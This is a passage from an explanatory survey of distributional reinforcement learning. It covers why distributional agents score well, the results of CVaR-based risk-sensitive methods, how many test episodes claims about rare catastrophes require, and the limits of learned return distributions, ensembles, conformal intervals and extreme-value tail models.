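A related test turned off sticky actions, which made the games deterministic. According to the paper's text, HL-Gauss and the squared error then performed about equally well, and both beat C51. But according to the plot's caption, HL-Gauss was ahead only in the deterministic games. Because these accounts conflict, the test is hard to use as evidence about noise.

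Sun, Jiang and Kong (2022), in *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?*, attribute the advantage to smaller gradients. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the gap between prediction and target, so it is large if an agent predicts 0 and the target is 50. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each class is the difference between two probabilities, which never exceeds 1. On eight simulated movement tasks, C51 and IQN versions of an agent had much smaller gradients than the mean-based version. The C51 version still did worse than the mean-based one on three of the tasks, so small gradients do not guarantee a better score. Sun and colleagues suspect that C51 fitted the distributions poorly on those three, but they did not measure this.

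More recent work also emphasises optimisation. *XQC* (2025) finds that cross-entropy, together with two kinds of normalisation, reduces the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest by orders of magnitude during training. An agent that uses all three achieved state-of-the-art sample efficiency across 70 control tasks, with far fewer parameters than its competitors.

### Steadier and more exact means

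Quantile agents can have an advantage even without neural networks. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared two tabular learners, one that stores the mean and one that stores 128 quantiles and averages them. The nine small environments combined three kinds of transitions with three kinds of rewards, and each setting was run 1,000 times. After 1,000 updates at its best learning rate, the quantile learner estimated the mean more accurately in every environment with heavy-tailed rewards. It also did better when only the transitions were random. In the fully deterministic environment, the mean learner was far more accurate.

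The difference comes from the size of the updates. An ordinary update moves the stored mean in proportion to the error, however large the error is, while quantile updates have a limited size. Quantile updates also bias the mean, but by no more than the bound given earlier for the Wasserstein distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and 128 quantiles, this bound is about 0.4, for returns that can range from 0 to 10.

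The same robustness can make a learner miss rare, large losses. Suppose an episode has a single reward, which is −1,000 with probability 0.1% and 0 otherwise, so its mean is −1. With a constant step size of 0.1, an ordinary learner's estimate drops by about 100 after each loss, and its long-run root-mean-square error is about 7. A learner with 200 quantiles moves each of them by at most 0.1, so its estimate stays near 0 and its error is only about 1. It estimates the mean better, but it puts the 5% CVaR near 0, when the true value is −20.

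Results from a 2019 expectile agent support a different explanation. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland et al.) introduced ER-DQN, which stores 11 expectiles and uses the corrected update described earlier. The middle expectile is the mean, so the tabular version of the method learns the mean exactly. Across 57 Atari games and three runs, ER-DQN had a substantially higher mean score than QR-DQN with 200 quantiles. It also beat an agent that stored 201 expectiles and used the naive update.

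Rowland and colleagues suggest that learning the mean exactly is partly responsible, and leave the question to later work. The result counts against a simple version of the auxiliary-task explanation, in which more predictions are always better, because the agent with 11 outputs per action beat those with about 200. But exact means can't explain in general why distributional agents score well, because DQN is also trained toward the exact mean and scores lower than QR-DQN, whose means are biased. An exact mean probably helps when the outcomes that quantiles miss contribute a lot to the average, and a biased but steadier estimate helps when noise is the bigger problem.

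### Theory in favour of learning the distribution

There is also a theoretical case that learning a distribution leads to better decisions about the mean. It rests on guarantees for limited data, which earlier convergence proofs did not provide. In *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023), Wang and colleagues prove a small-loss bound for an agent that minimises its total cost and fits cost distributions by maximum likelihood. Under this bound, the agent's shortfall from the best policy shrinks faster when the best policy's expected cost is low. They use costs because the corresponding bound for rewards is strongest when even the best policy earns almost nothing, and then there is hardly anything to learn.

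*More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024) replaces the expected cost in the bound with the variance of the cost. This second-order bound is always at least as strong, and it also helps when a task is nearly deterministic but has a high cost. In such tasks, the error can shrink in proportion to 1/N after N episodes, compared with 1/√N for a typical guarantee. The paper proves second-order bounds for agents that collect their own data and for agents that learn from a fixed data set, provided the data cover the policy one wants to match.

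An agent can benefit from learning the spread of outcomes even if it only uses the mean. Suppose a cost is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Estimating p with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 samples if p = 0.5 but only 99 if p = 0.01. A squared-error loss weights samples from high-variance and low-variance states equally, so noise from the high-variance states can spoil a shared model's estimates for the others. A likelihood gives more weight to errors in states where outcomes vary little.

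The guarantees assume distributional Bellman completeness, which means that an exact Bellman update of any distribution the model can represent must give another distribution it can represent. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this is stronger than the usual assumption about means. C51 does not generally satisfy it, since discounting moves returns off the grid. For one-step decisions, at least, the benefit does not require learning the distribution. The same paper reports that Pacchiano proved a second-order bound for that setting with a modified squared error, and the bound requires only an accurate model of the means.

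Farebrother and colleagues see no conflict between this theory and their results, because the statistical benefit does not depend on a cross-entropy loss or a grid. The theory shows that learning distributions can improve decisions under suitable conditions. It doesn't establish that this happened on Atari, and its guarantees cover the average cost, not the worst 5% of outcomes.

### What the experiments separate

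Comparing HL-Gauss with C51 is the most direct test of whether an agent needs the return distribution to score well. Both use a grid, a softmax and cross-entropy, but only C51 learns the return distribution, and HL-Gauss scored higher. A suitable classification loss is therefore enough to explain C51's lead over DQN on Atari. The comparison doesn't cover QR-DQN or IQN, which don't use cross-entropy. Their scores may come from steadier estimates of the mean, additional predictions, or something else.

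Better features may cause the higher scores, but this has not been established. Farebrother and colleagues froze the features of trained Atari agents and trained a new linear layer on top of them. Features from cross-entropy agents worked better than those from squared-error agents, and HL-Gauss features worked best, so good features don't require a return distribution. But the agents with better features had also played better and therefore seen different parts of the games, so their features could be a result of good play as well as a cause.

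Experiments with fixed features, where only the last layer learns, give conflicting evidence on whether distributional losses help by making optimisation easier or by producing better features. Imani and White found that the histogram loss improved predictions even with fixed features, which favours easier optimisation. In the control tasks of Lyle and colleagues, C51 lost its advantage when the features were fixed, which favours better features. The studies used different tasks and losses, so neither result refutes the other. A cleaner test would train C51's 51 outputs on Atari without letting them change the shared layers.

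Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about newer agents. Both study critics, the part of an agent that estimates returns for a separate policy, and use flow matching, which turns random noise into an estimate through a series of small learned steps. *Dual-Flow Reinforcement Learning with State-Aware Exploration* (2026) replaces an ordinary critic with one that models the return distribution and keeps the policy network the same. The agent then learns faster and ends with higher returns on two simulated tasks, a trotting dog and a running humanoid. However, the swap changes both what the critic predicts and how it is trained.

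In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) find that flow matching also works well when the critic estimates only the mean, and that modelling the return distribution explicitly can lower performance. They attribute the gains from flow matching to computing the estimate in several steps and training the network at each step. The improvement in the Dual-Flow study may therefore come from flow matching rather than from modelling the distribution.

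Many current agents do not use the tail of the return distribution. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares a squared-error critic with C51, QR-DQN and a third distributional critic. In all three distributional versions, the critic learns the full distribution, but the policy learns only from the mean.

### High scores with the wrong spread

C51's Atari results include a case where the score was high and the predicted risk was wrong. The emulator was deterministic, and C51's updates assume that the agent always takes the action with the highest mean return. The true return should therefore usually be a single value, apart from uncertainty about details not shown on screen. But the learned distributions were often close to bell curves. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the extra spread to the grid.

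Some of the predictions reflected real uncertainty. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on hidden variables, and for several frames C51 predicted two separate outcomes, one with the reward still to come and one without. An agent can learn this kind of uncertainty when it is common and resolves within a few frames. It may not learn about rare losses, because an agent that maximises the mean can ignore them with almost no drop in its average score.

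HL-Gauss shows that the average score depends little on the tail. It outscored C51 even though it replaces most of the return's spread with a bell curve of preset width, so a CVaR calculated from its output would mostly reflect that width. The audit described earlier also found almost no correlation between an agent's score and its rate of false risk predictions. A high average score is therefore not evidence for or against an agent having learned the tail accurately.

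## Results on risk-sensitive tasks, and how large a test a tail claim needs

Average scores reveal little about the tail, so in the most relevant experiments researchers train agents to avoid bad outcomes and then measure their worst returns. In the earliest trial, in 2018, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues trained IQN to choose actions by CVaR on Atari, but they reported average scores, not worst returns. Lim and Malik later measured the tail, but with few training runs and few real test episodes. Researchers ran larger tests in 2025 and 2026, and most of their agents had better tails than the baselines. Such a gain is evidence for distributional agents only if it comes from the learned distribution, and not from a corrected objective or a stronger learning algorithm.

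### Correcting the objective

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, ran the widest set of tests. Their agents maximise a weighted average of the return's quantiles, with at least as much weight on lower quantiles as on higher ones. CVaR is one such average. Another is Mean-CVaR, which adds ω times the mean to 1 − ω times the CVaR. For these two measures, training alternates between two steps:

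1. Take the learned return distribution at the start of the episode and use its α-quantile as a threshold.
2. Hold the threshold fixed and improve the policy, counting each point of return below the threshold more heavily than each point above it. The policy may depend on the reward collected so far.

With α = 0.2 and ω = 0.2, a point below the threshold has a weight of 0.2 + 0.8/0.2 = 4.2 and a point above it has a weight of 0.2, so a point below counts 21 times as much. The learned distribution matters because it supplies the threshold. Moghimi and Ku proved that the alternation never makes the objective worse, but it can converge to a poor policy, as Lim and Malik's running threshold can.

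In a simulated market where the price drifts back to its average, agents were trained for CVaR at 20%, with five training runs, and tested on 10,000 episodes. The baseline was DSAC, a distributional version of SAC, with the CVaR-greedy rule. The agent with the corrected objective had a similar CVaR to the baseline and a higher mean. Correcting the objective thus removed some needless caution without improving the tail.

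For other tasks, Moghimi and Ku built their method on TD3, a standard agent for continuous actions, and on TD3BC, its offline version that learns only from recorded data. The table shows the CVaR of the returns on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The CVaR level is 10% for the HIV task, which simulates drug treatment, and 20% for the three simulated robots.

| Task | TD3 or TD3BC, trained for the mean | The same with Mean-CVaR | Best earlier risk-sensitive agent |
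|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 76 | 93 | 70 |
| Hopper | 95 | 99 | 47 |
| Walker2D | 67 | 94 | 27 |
| HIV, offline | 37 | 44 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah, offline | 43 | 39 | 19 |
| Hopper, offline | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Walker2D, offline | 70 | 82 | 6 |

In every row, the agent trained for the mean already had a higher CVaR than the earlier risk-sensitive agents, all of which reapply the risk measure at each state. Much of the new method's lead over them therefore comes from TD3. The new objective raised the CVaR in five rows, though on Hopper the gain was smaller than the spread between training runs. It lowered the CVaR in two of the four offline rows. Moghimi and Ku suspect that the low quantiles were too noisy there because fewer samples determine them.

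The robot tasks also contain little rare risk. In HalfCheetah, the agent has a 10% chance of losing 70 points on each step where it runs too fast. The average loss is 7 points per fast step, and an agent that ran too fast for a whole 200-step episode would be penalized about 20 times, so even a risk-neutral agent has a reason to slow down.

In a portfolio task, learning a distribution barely improved the CVaR score until the objective included CVaR. The agent divides money between US shares, gold and cash for 63 trading days, about a quarter of a year. On data from after the training period, TD3BC had a CVaR score of 0.8. The new method scored 0.9 with ω = 1, where it learns a distribution but maximises the mean. It scored 31 with ω = 0.2 and 33 with ω = 0, where it maximises only CVaR.

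The evidence for the size of that gain is thin. With ω = 0, the score had a standard deviation of 41 across training runs, and the largest fall in the portfolio's value was no smaller than TD3BC's. The test data cover roughly 2021 to 2024, which is only 16 separate quarters, so the worst 20% amounts to about three quarters, however many overlapping episodes one draws. The 2008 financial crisis and the March 2020 crash are both in the training data.

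### Where the learned distribution helps

In one small task, the learned distribution does account for the gain. In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents on an 11-state chain in which a machine wears out and the agent decides at each step whether to replace it. Never replacing it gives the best average return but leads to a highly variable reward at the end. The best policy for CVaR at 10% replaces the machine just before that point.

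The agents learned from 100,000 recorded transitions, with four training runs each. IQN and Value Flows, both choosing actions by CVaR, found the best policy after about 600 training steps. Q-learning quickly found the policy with the best mean and kept it. C51 had not found the CVaR policy after 5,000 steps, although Groom and colleagues saw it solve a similar problem when it learned from fresh simulated returns. The CVaR-greedy rule works well here because most of the risk lies in a single choice near the end.

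Dong and colleagues also report that on a simulated robot task, Value Flows' predictions were three times closer to the true return distribution than those of C51 or CODAC. Groom and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups estimated the true distribution differently. Groom and colleagues simulated the policy whose returns the networks were predicting, while Dong and colleagues used episodes that a different agent had collected.

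Learned quantiles can also help as a training signal. Direct CVaR optimisation usually runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy using only the worst fraction α. With 20 episodes and α = 0.1, the update uses only two episodes. If both have the same return, for example because the agent ran out of time in each, they provide no learning signal. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second signal, based on learned quantiles, that uses all 20 episodes.

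The experiments used a maze with α = 0.1 and two control tasks with α = 0.2, with ten training runs for each. In the maze, the shortest route crosses a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30. If that reward is normally distributed, this lowers the CVaR at 10% by about 53 points, so a longer route is better. The original method failed to learn a sensible policy, while the new one quickly learned to take the longer route. In LunarLander, landing on the right half of the ground adds a reward with a standard deviation of 100. The new method had the highest CVaR on this task and almost always landed on the left.

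This gain comes from a different algorithm that uses learned quantiles. The comparison includes no standard distributional agent, because Luo and Delage judged from an earlier study that Lim and Malik's method did not work well. They also left out some common robot tasks where an agent can score well by wandering near its starting point, which makes it impossible to tell whether the agent is avoiding risk. In the tasks they kept, the agent faces the danger every time it enters the noisy region, so the danger is far easier to learn than a rare accident.

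### Gains without a return distribution

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* improves the tail with ordinary Q-learning on the augmented states of Bäuerle and Ott. Bäuerle and Ott's method penalizes the agent for its whole shortfall at the end of the episode. In a task that never ends, the agent never receives this penalty, and the values of an algorithm that keeps them bounded converge to zero everywhere. The newer method instead rewards the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. Without discounting, an agent with a shortfall of 10 receives 4 for an environment reward of 4, and then only 6 for an environment reward of 10.

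The test used a grid where a robot sometimes slips, with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 per crater. The researchers trained ten times, covered CVaR levels from 1% to 100%, and simulated 10,000 episodes for each policy. At low CVaR levels, the new policies had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral one and took a longer route with fewer craters.

State augmentation has to round the amount still needed to a grid, which guarantees the CVaR only to within γΔ/((1 − γ)α), where Δ is the grid spacing. With γ = 0.9, 5,000 grid points and penalties of at most 10, this bound is about 0.4 at α = 1 but 36 at α = 0.01. The method avoids the errors of a learned return distribution, but its own error bound still grows as α shrinks.

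*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied CVaR to Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many futures from the current state and keeping statistics for each branch. Its planners store a distribution for each action, choose by its CVaR plus an exploration bonus, and pass a single number back to the previous step. On five tasks, including Bäuerle and Ott's betting game, these planners had better static CVaRs and fewer catastrophes than planners that store means.

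The comparison can't separate the effect of the stored tail information, which Trinh and colleagues credit, from the effect of changing the objective. The baselines maximised the mean, in tasks built so that the best action for the mean differs from the best one for CVaR. Each stored sample is also one reward plus a single CVaR estimate for everything after it, rather than a sample of the total return. The method therefore targets dynamic CVaR, and its good results on static CVaR depend on the two agreeing in these tasks.

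*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas. The robot reached the goal more often and collided less than risk-neutral versions. The agent learns quantiles of its total cost, but the CVaR applies to a separate record of safety violations. In the loss as printed, the CVaR penalty does not depend on the network's weights, so minimising it alone would not change the policy. The robot's better results are therefore weak evidence about the learned distribution.

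Their estimate of the violation costs can also exaggerate risk, because it replaces each recorded cost with a small bell curve. In an illustration with costs between 0 and 1, the curves have a standard deviation of 0.3. If every recorded cost were 0, this smoothing alone would make the estimated average of the worst 5% about 0.6, regardless of the number of samples.

### How many episodes a test needs

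If each episode has a probability p of catastrophe, the probability of seeing no catastrophe in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes needed for the standard error of the estimate of p to fall to p/10.

| Probability of catastrophe | None in 100 episodes | None in 1,000 | None in 10,000 | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one | Episodes to estimate it within about 10% |
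|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 29,956 | 1 million |

If a test runs for n episodes without a catastrophe, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a catastrophe per episode is below about 3/n. For 100 episodes, that bound is 3%.

Comparing two policies takes more episodes than testing one. A test at the 5% significance level needs about 47,000 episodes of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that one reduces the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%.

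A CVaR estimate uses only the worst fraction α of the episodes, so at α = 0.01 a test of 1,000 episodes bases its estimate on ten outcomes. Suppose the return is −100 with probability 0.5% and 0 otherwise, so that the true CVaR at 1% is −50. A test of 1,000 episodes contains five disasters on average, and each lowers the estimate by 10. About one test in eight contains two disasters or fewer and gives an estimate of −20 or better. The 10,000 episodes in the trading and crater tests are ample for the outcomes those tasks contain, with 2,000 outcomes in the tail at α = 0.2 and 100 at α = 0.01. However, a disaster with a probability of 0.01% per episode would not appear in more than a third of tests that size.

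Test results are weaker evidence that a policy is safe when the same results were used to choose it from several candidates. If ten policies each have a 1% chance of catastrophe per episode and each is tested for 100 episodes, the chance that at least one has no catastrophes is about 99%. The chosen policy therefore needs to be tested again on new episodes.

Running more episodes of one trained agent also doesn't show how the next training run will turn out. If one run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 59% chance that five runs will produce none. A claim about the training method, rather than about one finished agent, therefore needs many training runs.

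A simulator can reduce the number of episodes needed if the tester can make disasters more common and then correct for the change. If the tester raises the probability of a disaster from 0.1% to 10% and gives each disaster a weight of 0.01, they can estimate the original probability to within about 10% using 1,000 episodes instead of 100,000. The tester has to know which events to make more common and how likely they really are. The estimated probability of any disaster that the simulator doesn't contain will still be zero.

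### What the return distribution leaves out

Suppose an agent has tried an action 20 times and received a reward of 5 each time. A distribution fitted to these results puts all its probability on 5. But if the action had a 5% chance of disaster on each try, 20 safe tries in a row would happen 36% of the time. With a uniform prior over the probability of disaster, the chance of disaster on the next try is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

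Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains however much data the agent collects, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements et al., 2019) separates the two by training two quantile networks that differ only by chance. Half the average squared difference between their quantiles measures epistemic uncertainty. The covariance of their quantiles across quantile levels measures aleatoric uncertainty, because both networks should learn the same real spread while their independent errors cancel on average.

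For example, suppose each network stores two quantiles. If one predicts 4 and 6 and the other predicts 0 and 2, the covariance is 1 and half the average squared difference is 8. Both networks predict the same small spread of outcomes, but around very different means. With only one network, the small spread would be the only measure of uncertainty.

Clements and colleagues built an agent that uses both estimates, and it outscored other versions of DQN on MinAtar. This result concerns average scores, so it doesn't establish that either estimate is accurate in the tail. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is still not routine in newer methods. Value Flows gives more weight in training to transitions with a high estimated return variance, but Dong and colleagues say it remains unclear how to separate the two in their method.

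A learned distribution can also be exactly right for the training environment but wrong where the agent is deployed. If a simulated robot loses 100 points with probability 0.1%, its CVaR at 1% is −10. If worn brakes raise that probability to 1% on the real robot, the CVaR is −100, and the agent could not detect the change from its training data. Learning from recorded data adds another mismatch, since a new policy visits situations that the policy that collected the data rarely reached.

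Some harms never enter the return. In the robot task of Enwerem and colleagues, the basic cost depends on the distance to the goal. With that cost alone, hitting an obstacle affects the return only by delaying the robot, so even a perfect return distribution would not distinguish a collision from a detour that caused the same delay. Even when the reward includes a harm, discounting reduces its effect on the return. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 10 at step 50 lowers the return by less than 1.

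### Ensembles, conformal intervals and tail models

An ensemble extends the two-network idea to several networks and treats differences between their predictions as a warning. This works if the predictions differ where data are scarce, which is commonly encouraged by training each network on its own random resample of the data. A disaster that occurs once in a large data set is then missing from about 37% of the resamples, so the networks' predictions about it will probably differ. If a disaster never occurred in the data, it is missing from every resample, and all the networks can predict that the action is safe. Prasad's five-network ensemble removed some false risks but could not have revealed a danger absent from the data its networks shared.

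Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the shape of the return distribution. It runs the policy for n episodes and sorts the returns. If the next episode comes from the same process, its return is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, so the chance that it falls below the k-th lowest is at most k/(n + 1). With 999 episodes, the next return has at most a 0.1% chance of falling below the lowest one observed. With 99 episodes, the smallest rate this method can guarantee is 1%.

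The guarantee holds only on average over possible test samples. In about one test in 20, the lowest of 99 returns is so high that more than 3% of future episodes fall below it. The guarantee also holds only on average over starting situations, so the bound can fail every time in a dangerous situation that occurs in 1% of episodes.

Complete returns are often unavailable in long tasks, so Gan and colleagues use real rewards for a limited number of steps and the learned return distribution for the rest. Their intervals did well in simulations with a 90% target. With γ = 0.99 and 100 real steps, the learned part keeps 37% of its weight, so its errors can affect the interval. When the recorded episodes come from a different policy, the method must reweight them, which requires data on everything the new policy might do.

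Extreme-value models try to go beyond the worst outcome in the data. They rest on a theorem from the 1970s: for many distributions, losses beyond a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves,

Pr(loss − u > y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. (At ξ = 0, the curve is exp(−y/β).) One fits β and ξ to the losses above the threshold and extends the curve to rarer ones.

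Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes lose more than 50 points, and the generalized Pareto distribution that best fits the excess losses has scale β = 10 and shape ξ = 0.2. The estimated average loss in the worst 0.1% of episodes is then 137 points, but only one observed episode is that far into the tail. With 50 losses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.17. If β stays at 10, changing ξ by 0.2, a little more than one standard error, moves the estimate to 99 (ξ = 0) or 224 (ξ = 0.4).

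The extension also assumes that the worst losses have the same kind of cause as the moderate ones. Data on scrapes against a wall may help predict harder collisions, but not a battery fire. Returns with only a few possible values, such as death or survival, don't fit a smooth curve. Haußmann and Kandemir's smooth density, which did well on rare catastrophes, has the same weakness. Bounded rewards with discounting also limit how low the return can go, but a fitted tail with positive ξ has no such limit, so it assigns some probability to losses that can't happen.
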